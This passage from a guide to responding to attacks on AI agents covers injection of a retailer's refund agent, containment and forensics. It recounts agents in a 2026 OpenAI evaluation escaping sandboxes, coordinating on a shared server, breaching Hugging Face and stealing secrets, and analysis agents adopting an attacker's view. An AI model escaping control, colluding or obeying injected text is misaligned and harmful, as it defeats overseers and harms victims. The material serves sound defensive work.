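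### Preserving the evidence

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the retriever's database and, where possible, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This is sound advice unless the agent would keep paying out money during a long copying process, such as one that takes an hour.

Pellworth can usually avoid the conflict. Its traces are already in a separate store, so only unfinished sessions, the agent's memory, temporary files and the current settings exist solely on the running system. Switching off the refund tool affects none of these, so the analyst can do that first and then spend ten minutes copying them. But the analyst should copy them before shutting down a server, unless the damage is growing by the minute.

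Responders should also write down every action they take, with the time and their name. Otherwise an investigator who finds a deleted account a month later won't know whether a responder or the intruder deleted it.

### Containment options

| Option | Speed | Disruption at Pellworth | Evidence at risk | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | Seconds | One customer waits | Almost none, if the software saves the session | The same attack in other sessions |
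| Remove a tool | Minutes | Staff handle refunds; the agent still answers questions | Very little; the trace still shows attempts to call the tool | Misuse of the other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, or longer if programs share them | Everything that uses the credential stops | Details of what the credential could do, unless somebody saves them | Use of other credentials, including any the intruder created |
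| Cut network access | Minutes | The agent can't reach the model, mail or payments | Logs that the server sends elsewhere | Actions inside the isolated part of the network |
| Stop a class of workloads | Minutes to hours | All customer-service sessions stop | Memory and temporary files of the running programs | Use of accounts and files left behind |
| Withdraw a model | Hours to days | Every application that uses the model stops or switches to another | The chance to repeat the attack on the same model, if nobody keeps a copy | Attacks that also work on the replacement |

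The speeds apply only if engineers have already built and tested the switches. Without a switch for the refund tool, somebody has to edit the application and deploy a new version, which could take most of the morning.

CoSAI's advice on short-term containment depends on the type of application. For a plain chatbot, CoSAI suggests stricter input checks, content filters and less randomness in the model's answers. For an application with memory, it adds isolating sessions and resetting the memory. For one that retrieves documents, it adds quarantining the source. For agents, it recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions.

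Pellworth should remove the refund tool to stop the attack. Pausing the 12 sessions would not prevent a thirteenth email from starting another. Revoking the payment credential would also stop the attack, but requests in progress might fail halfway and leave orders in an inconsistent state. Withdrawing the model would leave customers without answers about warranties, and the white text might work just as well on the next model.

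The larger measures are for incidents where the team doesn't know what the agent can reach, or the model itself is the problem, as when OpenAI suspended access to its long-running agent.

### Deciding when to resume

An agent may have stopped misbehaving only because it lost the chance. Before restarting it, the team should know how the incident happened, have a fix that blocks the cause and has passed a retest, and have removed any accounts or credentials left behind. The team also needs an alert that would catch a second attempt, even by a different route.

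CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria for each phase, approval from leadership and closer monitoring than usual. Pellworth could bring back unattended refunds with the new date check and a $50 limit, and have staff read every refund session for two days. If they find no problems, Pellworth could restore the $200 limit.

Sometimes the team will understand only part of what it finds. Suppose the traces also contained order lookups that nobody could explain. Pellworth could restart the agent without the lookup tool, but it shouldn't restore full access just because the refund problem is over.

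### OpenAI's alerts and decisions from May to July 2026

The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases had no direct internet access. They could fetch software packages from an internal server running the program Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began using that server as a message board in May, leaving notes for one another. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

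On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They found the agents using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June.

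The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for packages) and add-ons that could run commands. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a replacement server, blocked the weakness they had found and removed the shared credential from new workloads.

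On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber security evaluations. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert on those days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

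At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59, they controlled the machine that the server ran on. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of programs that run together) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. Over the day, they blocked ExploitGym completely, initially denied the research sandboxes all outbound network access and removed the package server from that environment.

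OpenAI did not learn whom its agents had attacked until it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials the agents had stored in an outside account. The credentials were among files that responders had preserved before removing them from the account. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attackers had used them, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If responders had deleted the files without keeping copies, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

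To withdraw a model quickly, a company has to know where all the copies are. OpenAI's shutdown continued for another nine days. By 23 July, it had stopped all workloads it knew involved the family of research models behind most of the attack, and had locked the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that was still receiving a little traffic.

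### Failures in detection, escalation and authority

| Date | Main failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Escalation | A team saw the message board and the internet access, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Authority | The alert worked and the investigation found the source, but the run continued |
| 7 July | Authority | OpenAI restarted the evaluations without understanding what the message board meant for containment |
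| 8 to 18 July | Detection | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
| 19 July | Escalation | The alert worked, but stopping the runs took more than five hours to begin |

Better detection would have helped most during the break-in. Before then, people already had much of the information they needed. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response in July were unaware of the board and its significance.

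The June decision was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a port sweep during the test would have looked less alarming than one on a payroll server. But the responders also knew that the agents were using a shared server to get further into the network. Because hacking was normal inside the test, a better criterion would have been whether the activity crossed the test's boundary.

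OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests the rules were unclear in June, although the on-call staff may have had the authority but misjudged the risk.

Critics have been harsher about July. Jake Williams, an IANS expert, argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the package server and failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". Agents had been trying to get past the restrictions for two months. Although nobody had known about the flaw they used to get out the second time, those attempts were reason enough to watch the rebuilt server closely or to restart only a few runs at first.

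OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have".

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before this change, the run continued because nobody made the case for stopping it.

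The delay before a pause can reach an hour, because OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to notify staff after a monitor detects the activity. The company is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to the page.

If the rule had applied on 19 July and the page had gone out with the alert, the runs would have stopped by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. On 27 June, the rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in, but only if the monitor had rated a port sweep as severe. It would have made no difference on 7 July, because it doesn't cover restarts.

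The obvious cost is that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real after half an hour of investigation, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss that a justified stop prevents. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose Pellworth switches off unattended refunds for four hours. Staff then have to handle about 830 refunds at $3 each, or roughly $2,500 in total. A real attacker who sends 67 emails an hour and succeeds with a quarter of them would take about $12,000 in that time. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2,500 / 14,500, or about 17%. An alert from Pellworth's two-stage detector has a 29% chance of being real, so pausing is justified even before anyone investigates.

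But if each of the roughly 20 false alerts a day led to a four-hour stop, the stops would cost $50,000 a day and the agent would hardly ever issue a refund. Pausing only the session in question would cost about $60 a day. Pellworth can therefore use the rule freely for single sessions and reserve the wider stop for P0 and P1 alerts.

When a false alarm stops a training run, the main loss is idle hardware, because engineers can resume the run from its last saved state. Leaving 10,000 processors idle for two hours would cost $60,000, assuming $3 an hour for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports an outside estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, as much as 67 to 250 such stops. This comparison excludes the harm to Hugging Face and the two weeks for which OpenAI paused some of its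 training.

It is harder to predict how often false stops will happen. OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents raised no alerts at the highest level, so a rule limited to severe alerts would have stopped nothing. False stops may be more common in training and evaluation, where agents face very hard tasks with fewer safeguards. Monitoring also takes computing power even when it raises no alerts. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

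Under this rule, staff who have had to explain three needless stops may also be too quick to call the fourth alert false, or may press for a lower severity rating. At Pellworth, any customer can send white text and might do so just to shut down refunds. The company should stop refunds for everyone only after an unauthorised payment has gone through, not after every attempt.

An incident on 20 September showed how the procedure can fail. An agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. With a 30-minute limit, the run should have stopped within about 50 minutes of the first contact, but it took about two and a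 half hours.

Part of the explanation is that an automatic stop failed and engineers had to end the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, an Israeli news report citing Fortune. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI had misread some alerts. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes took this to mean that the agent hadn't reached the outside service, although its requests had gone out. A reviewer could mistake such an alert for a false alarm well within 30 minutes.

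OpenAI revised its response procedures again and decided not to return that model to training. It also paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI will resume only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, and that it expects to pause again. This at least sets a condition for restarting, but whether OpenAI is "confident" depends largely on the judgement of the people who want to resume.

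### OpenAI's claim about earlier detection

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test, not from METR, an outside evaluator that studied the agents' behaviour separately.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", which a useful model reviewer should catch.

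The claim is still weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI used findings from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case that helped shape it. The claim also doesn't include the number of false alarms, so the monitor might have paged staff that night only because it pages them often.

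Even a timely page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The first data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. A page a day earlier, followed by a pause within 30 minutes, would have come about four and a half hours before an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. But agents in several evaluations were using that board, so if responders had paused only the run that triggered the alert, agents in the other runs could have carried on.

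### How the published guidance compares

The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues applies to any kind of cyber incident. CoSAI adds AI examples to each of the guide's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "respond", for example, it suggests switching to a safe earlier version of the model, limiting the rate of requests and revoking leaked keys. The NIST advice most relevant to OpenAI's case is to share lessons, as the sighting in late May was, without waiting for an incident to end. That advice is not specific to AI.

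OWASP's guide treats declaring an incident as a separate decision and has a section on response-time obligations. Both would have been relevant on 27 June, when responders had explained the activity but treated it as something that could continue.

CoSAI gives the most detail on containment and restarts. A company that followed its advice on phased recovery and closer monitoring would probably have restarted fewer evaluations on 7 July and watched them more carefully. CoSAI also tells companies to settle who has authority and to set their own thresholds for decisions. OpenAI's 30 minutes is one possible threshold.

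CoSAI's containment advice is less suited to agents that cooperate across separate runs. Disabling one agent's tools does little when hundreds of others can read its notes on a shared server. For this reason, IANS recommends comparing activity across runs. Responders also need to be able to stop a group of agents at once. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

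Pellworth has only one agent, but the agent's sessions share a payment credential, a document store and a mail server. Pellworth's plan should list what the sessions share, so that at 10:15 the analyst can tell whether pausing one session will be enough.

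## Reconstructing what happened

Once containment has stopped the losses, investigators have to explain them. They fix a time window, link related records and put the events in order. Then they look for the first harmful input, list the affected data and credentials, test other explanations and write down what they still don't know. One person could do this for a Pellworth refund in an afternoon, but Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 events to explain and used language models for much of the reading.

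### A late refund with no white text

Before Pellworth's engineers add the date check to the refund code, they run it over the past month's payments. It finds the three coffee-machine refunds and nine others, all from one night three weeks earlier. One of the nine is a $164 refund for a stand mixer delivered 75 days before. The customer wrote that the mixer arrived cracked, and the email contains no hidden text.

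The investigator's initial time window is the night of the nine payments, but the cause may predate the first loss. The window should therefore start before the latest change to anything the agent used, including the system prompt, policy documents, refund code and model, and extend until related activity stops. In this case, it runs from Monday afternoon to Tuesday noon.

The trace identifier links the refund request to the email, the order lookup and the payment. It doesn't appear in the document store's change history, because staff edit policies outside customer sessions. The investigator matches that history to the trace by the document's name and version, then uses staff sign-in logs to connect the editing account to a particular laptop.

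| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:52 | Document store | A supervisor's account changes the limit for damaged goods from 30 to 300 days, creating version 6 of the returns policy |
| Tuesday 07:46:10 | Mail log | The customer's email arrives |
| 07:46:14 | Trace, order database | The order lookup returns the correct delivery date |
| 07:46:17 | Trace | The retriever returns the passage from version 6 |
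| 07:46:21 | Trace, payment system | The agent requests $164, and the payment goes through |
| 09:20 | Document store | The same account restores the 30-day limit, creating version 7 |

To find the first harmful input, the investigator works backwards from the payment and asks whether the refund would have happened without each input. The email was an ordinary request that the agent should have refused under the 30-day limit. The refund depended on the passage from version 6, so the first harmful input is Monday evening's edit, made almost 13 hours before the payment.

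The team next lists what the edit affected. The traces show that version 6 reached the model in 2,400 sessions. Nine of those sessions ended in a late refund, for a total of $1,130. Six of the refunds, worth $870, went to one card. No session opened another customer's order, so there is no sign of a data leak. Nothing suggests that anyone copied the agent's payment credential either, but the team should suspend the supervisor's account until it knows who used it.

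### Injection, model error or dishonest employee

| Explanation | What the trace would show | Record that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction from somebody with no authority over refunds | Mail log or document store, for who supplied the text |
| Model error | Correct facts, the correct policy, no planted instruction and a refund that contradicts them | Order database, for the true delivery date |
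| Employee who manipulates the agent | A policy or system prompt that somebody on the staff has changed | Change history, for the account and the old and new text |
| Employee who bypasses the agent | No session that matches the payment | Payment system and sign-in logs, for who used the credential |

The most useful record in the mixer case is the passage the model received, with its version number. The passage contains no instruction to the agent, which counts against prompt injection. It also permits the refund, so the model made no error in following it. The timing supports this conclusion, because occasional misreadings would be scattered over the month, but all nine refunds fall within 14 and a half hours.

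That leaves the edit, which might have been a typo of one zero, but an honest editor would probably have reported the mistake after correcting it, and six refunds to one card would be a strange coincidence. An outsider might have stolen the supervisor's password, but the sign-in log shows the supervisor's usual laptop and a second authentication step.

A dishonest supervisor is the best explanation, but the records don't show who was at the keyboard or connect the supervisor to the cardholder. The investigator should report both gaps and leave them to the lawyers and the personnel department.

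### Reruns and the agent's own account

If an engineer sends the mixer email to Pellworth's agent today, the retriever will return version 7 and the agent will probably refuse. The model, the agent's memory and the order database may also have changed since the event. Even when nothing has changed, randomness can keep a rerun from reproducing the event, as with the coffee-machine email. Sometimes nobody can run the model. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so outside investigators had to work from its records.

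Replaying the saved inputs is more informative. The engineer can run the stored session on the same model version with a dummy payment tool, 40 times with the 300-day passage and 40 times with the 30-day passage. If the agent pays in 37 of the first 40 runs and in none of the others, that is good evidence that the edit could cause the refund, although the proof that it did so on Tuesday still comes from the original trace.

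The 40 runs without a refund don't show that the model never makes this mistake. A model that wrongly pays one late request in 1,000 has a 96% chance of getting through 40 runs without an error.

If an engineer asks the agent why it paid, the answer comes from a new model call, which has no memory of the original computation and works from whatever text the engineer supplies. The answer may give a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. Reasoning that the model wrote at the time is better evidence, and the note it left on the ticket is evidence too, but the investigator has to check the claims in both against the order, mail and payment records. For example, the coffee-machine note mentioned only a warranty question.

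### Language models in Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face used language models to detect the July intrusion and then to reconstruct it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later and longer account, makes the detection look less impressive. Several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody connected them in time. The first data left Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, more than 57 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting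 so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes on any day.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as their base. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators matched these logs to shell commands and then to Hugging Face's own server records. They recovered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. By noze's daily counts, 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. Most victims can't expect to obtain an attacker's logs, and without them Hugging Face would have known much less about what happened outside its own systems.

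Analysis agents built on a language model read the full log. They drew up the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. According to noze, a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, and investigators found the rest after decoding the traffic. A company that relied on the text search alone could have left the other three-quarters in use.

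Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

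Similar filters affected the Purdue auditor's tests, so Pellworth should expect the same problem. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. Pellworth may not need a model as large as GLM-5.2 to examine a few dozen sessions, but it should test this on old traces, including some that contain attacks.

Hugging Face estimates that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but no second team did the same work by hand for comparison. Those hours also cover only part of the investigation, since the company published its first account three days after the attack ended and the full timeline on 27 July. The models probably still saved a great deal of time, because a person spending one minute on each action would need 293 hours to read 17,600 actions once.

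Hugging Face used other records as well as the attackers' commands to work out which data was affected. The agents had read an internal database, but network traffic records ruled out bulk copying from it, according to noze. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to contain material from cyber security tests. Published software also matched its expected fingerprints. These checks are strong because they use records that the agents' commands didn't produce, but noze points out that the timeline is still the victim's own account and has no outside confirmation.

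The agents' motive was harder to establish. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. Both are reasonable interpretations of a list of commands, but investigators who could read the agents' reasoning reached a somewhat different conclusion.

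### The METR and Redwood review

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack from OpenAI's side in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

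The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, because the test's developers had included software flaws that can't always be exploited. The developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. No outside attacker was involved. For many agents, the first harmful input was an impossible task, followed by messages from other agents that they may have treated as instructions.

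OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and how they worked together. The review did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded the May message boards and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's systems. So the review can show why agents joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI's responders should have stopped them earlier.

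The reviewers also did not look for the cause in the models' training. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations should examine training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI over three visits.

Their sample changed between visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for studying the attack but would overstate how common attackers were among the agents. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for the message board's name. Together the sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents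 in these tests, so the sample describes only the agents that found the board.

To check for missing transcripts, the reviewers picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the action that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, although gaps within transcripts meant that only a little over 90% of activity was recorded. A sample of 100 can't give much more precision than that, because even if the reviewers had traced every message in it, as many as 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the data.

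The order of events was less certain. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are adequate for charts of hourly activity but would be poor evidence that one agent acted ten seconds before another.

In a smaller random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The best estimate is 30%, but with so few agents the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

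Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Safety filters also interfered with this work until OpenAI gave the reviewers access without them.

These analysis agents made serious mistakes:

- One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time.
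- One invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- One described a malicious change that an agent had submitted to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

The last mistake, in which the analysis agent adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading, is the most worrying because checking every fact might not reveal it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

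People misread the evidence too. The reviewers took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records before OpenAI copied them.

The review was partly independent. METR took no payment, and the reviewers wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond the ones marked. But OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information. The reviewers also admitted that, while drafting, they considered whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or verify its claims. OpenAI separately hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings.

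Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. Both judgements are plausible, and together they make a good case for having models read everything and people decide what to believe.

### Research on AI help for responders

Hugging Face and the METR reviewers learned about AI assistance while using it on a real case. Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison between methods, because every method gets the same incidents. At the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented a method for planning what responders should do after an attack. It has three parts:

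1. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. They built 500 from attacks in their own test network, and two larger models generated the rest.
2. During an incident, software takes details such as the names of known vulnerabilities from the logs, looks them up in outside databases and adds the results to the model's input.
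3. The model proposes three possible actions. It then simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each and selects the action with the shortest average recovery.

The simulation tracks six goals: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, preventing a repeat and restoring service. Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it doesn't bring the expected end of the recovery any closer. This definition covers useless commands but not false statements about who attacked, which would matter more in a reconstruction.

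If the model proposes a useless action with probability *h*, and its proposals are independent, the chance that all *N* proposals are useless is *h* to the power *N*. Nobody knows *h* exactly, so the researchers estimate it from *L* test actions. The chance that the true value is at least ε above the estimate is no more than

e^(−2ε²L)

Suppose 6 of 30 test actions are useless, an estimated rate of 20%. With 99% confidence, the true rate is below about 48%. If the three proposals are independent, the chance that all of them are useless is then below 0.48³, or 11%. But proposals from one model reading the same logs may well share a mistake, which would make the true chance higher.

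Having one good proposal among the three helps only if the simulation picks it. The paper proves that it will under the condition

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest saving in time from a useful action, J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times, and η measures the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2. If the longest recoveries take 13 steps and the smallest saving is one step, η must be below 1/364, or about 0.003. Few models are likely to predict a real network that accurately. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when it isn't met, though tests would have to show that it does.

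The researchers tested the method on logs from 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms. They counted one unit of time for each action and two for an action with unnecessary steps. Recovery took 13.46 units on average, 17% less than the 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract matches the comparison with OpenAI's o3, which averaged 17.28. The method failed to complete the recovery in 3% of cases and Gemini in 3.3%, so most of the gain came from shorter plans.

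Training made the biggest difference. The average rose to 25.68 units without it, compared with 20.87 without the simulations and 14.68 without the outside lookups. But on a separate accuracy test, according to the paper, training mainly taught the model to write actions in the style of its examples. The model usually chose the right type of action even before training.

The method can run on a company's own hardware, which would have avoided the refusals Hugging Face met. But the incidents were conventional ones, such as ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, and the larger models date from 2025. The units don't convert into hours, and no working analysts took part. Hammar and colleagues name a trial with security staff as the main next step. The current results don't show whether the tool makes responders faster or more accurate, or just gives them another plan to check.

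*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, by Gao, Hammar and Li, addresses another weakness, that a model can lose track of earlier findings during a long incident. Their agent predicts which alerts should come next if its theory of the attack is right. When the real alerts differ, it revises the theory and plans again. They claim recoveries up to 23% faster than those planned by leading general-purpose models, again on recorded incidents. The published prompt for revising the theory includes the incident logs and is written for GPT-5.2, so a company using that version would have to send its logs to an outside provider.

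Investigators can use the idea without the software. At Pellworth, the model-error theory predicted that late refunds would be scattered over the month, but the payment records contradicted this.

### Checking what a model reports

A model that reads logs also reads whatever an attacker has put in them. At Pellworth, an attacker might address the next white text to the investigator's model and describe the session as an approved test. Hammar and colleagues used logs of conventional attacks, so their results give little information about this risk. Wijk and colleagues raise the related concern that an analysis agent that reads thousands of messages between cooperating agents might become more likely to cooperate with them.

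The analysis model should therefore not be able to close alerts, change records or send anything outside the company. Marking the log text as data may help, but it is no more reliable here than in the customer-service agent. Pellworth can test its setup by adding a harmless instruction to a copy of an old trace and checking whether the model's conclusion changes. If a trace mentions an approved test, the analyst should look for the test plan, as with any other alert.

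Fabricated findings need a different check. The model should give a record identifier and a quotation for every claim, so that ordinary code can confirm that the record exists and contains the quoted words. An analyst then has to read the record in context, because a real quotation can be used to support a false conclusion. Totals should come from a database query, which might have exposed the missing data in the METR reviewers' draft chart.

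Spot checks find only some errors. If a model's report contains 200 findings and 10 are false, an analyst who checks 20 at random has a 34% chance of missing all 10. It makes sense to sample the background details but check every finding that would lead someone to revoke a credential, notify a customer or accuse an employee.

The analyst also has to look for what the model left out. They can take a few events known from other records, such as customer complaints or payments, and check that they appear in the model's timeline. They can also give the same records to a model from a different developer without showing it the first model's answer. Agreement between the two is weak evidence, since the same text may have misled both models, but a disagreement shows the analyst which record to check.

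## Finding, fixing and retesting vulnerabilities

The date check ended late refunds at Pellworth, but a customer's email can still steer the agent. Two weeks after the check goes live, the model reviewer flags the agent's reply to an email about a late parcel because the reply contains another customer's name and home address. According to the trace, a hidden paragraph in the email asked for the details of a different order, and the agent looked them up and included them in its reply.

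The analyst can block the sender within minutes, but removing the weakness takes longer. The team has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, identify every system that shares that cause and rank the repair against other work. It then applies a temporary control, makes the repair, retests it and watches for the problem to return.

### Reproducing the failure and finding its cause

An engineer replays the stored session with a dummy mail tool and invented customer records, changing one thing at a time.

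| Change to the replay | Runs that requested the other order | Runs that sent the address |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Hidden paragraph removed | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Stricter system prompt | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Order tool limited to the customer's own orders | 13 of 40, all refused | 0 of 40 |

The leak depended on two weaknesses. The model followed the hidden text, and the order tool returned any order to any session because only an instruction in the system prompt restricted the agent to the customer's own orders. Restricting the tool itself is the better fix because it works no matter how persuasive the email is. Even with this fix, the model still requested the wrong order in about a third of the runs, and it could misuse another tool the same way.

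### Five causes and their fixes

| Cause | What the records show | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The same request gives the same wrong result every time | Patch |
| Excessive permission | A tool accepts a request that the task didn't require | Permission change |
| Model behaviour | The facts and the policy are correct, but the model breaks the policy in some runs | Filter, retrained classifier, further model training, rollback to an earlier model |
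| Poisoned data or memory | Unrelated sessions go wrong after reading the same passage or memory entry | Rollback of the data, with limits on who can change it |
| Compromised dependency | Traces look normal, but build logs show a new component version and EDR shows unfamiliar connections | Rollback to a clean version and new credentials |

A software flaw is usually the easiest kind of vulnerability to deal with. For Pellworth's missing date check, an engineer can write a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards, then run it whenever the code changes.

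The team can find excessive permissions by comparing what a credential allows with what the agent has done with it. Suppose the payment credential also allows changes to a supplier's bank details, and 90 days of payment logs contain no such request. The team can remove that permission with little risk of breaking anything, though it should first ask the finance department about yearly tasks.

Fixes for model behaviour usually make failures less frequent without eliminating them. A filter might remove invisible text from emails before the model reads them. Engineers can retrain a guard classifier that missed the attack, but they have to include many wordings of it, along with legitimate emails that resemble them. Otherwise the classifier may flag every customer who mentions the returns team. When a company rents the main model, the provider normally does any further training. Rolling back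 to an earlier model helps if an update caused the problem, but it also undoes the update's fixes and is possible only while the provider still offers the old version.

Poisoned data lasts longer than an ordinary injection. According to Dehghantanha's survey, an instruction in a prompt lasts for one session, while a poisoned document remains in the search index and a planted note remains in the agent's memory. Deleting the document from the document store may therefore leave a copy in the index until someone rebuilds the index. At Pellworth, restoring the 30-day limit ended the late mixer refunds, but the underlying weakness was that one supervisor could change the refund policy alone, so the lasting fix is to require a second person's approval.

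Dehghantanha says a supply-chain attack persists through the update channel, because a compromised supplier can keep sending malicious updates to its customers. A company may have installed the supplier's component in places nobody remembers, so it next has to find every copy.

### Component inventories and the LiteLLM compromise

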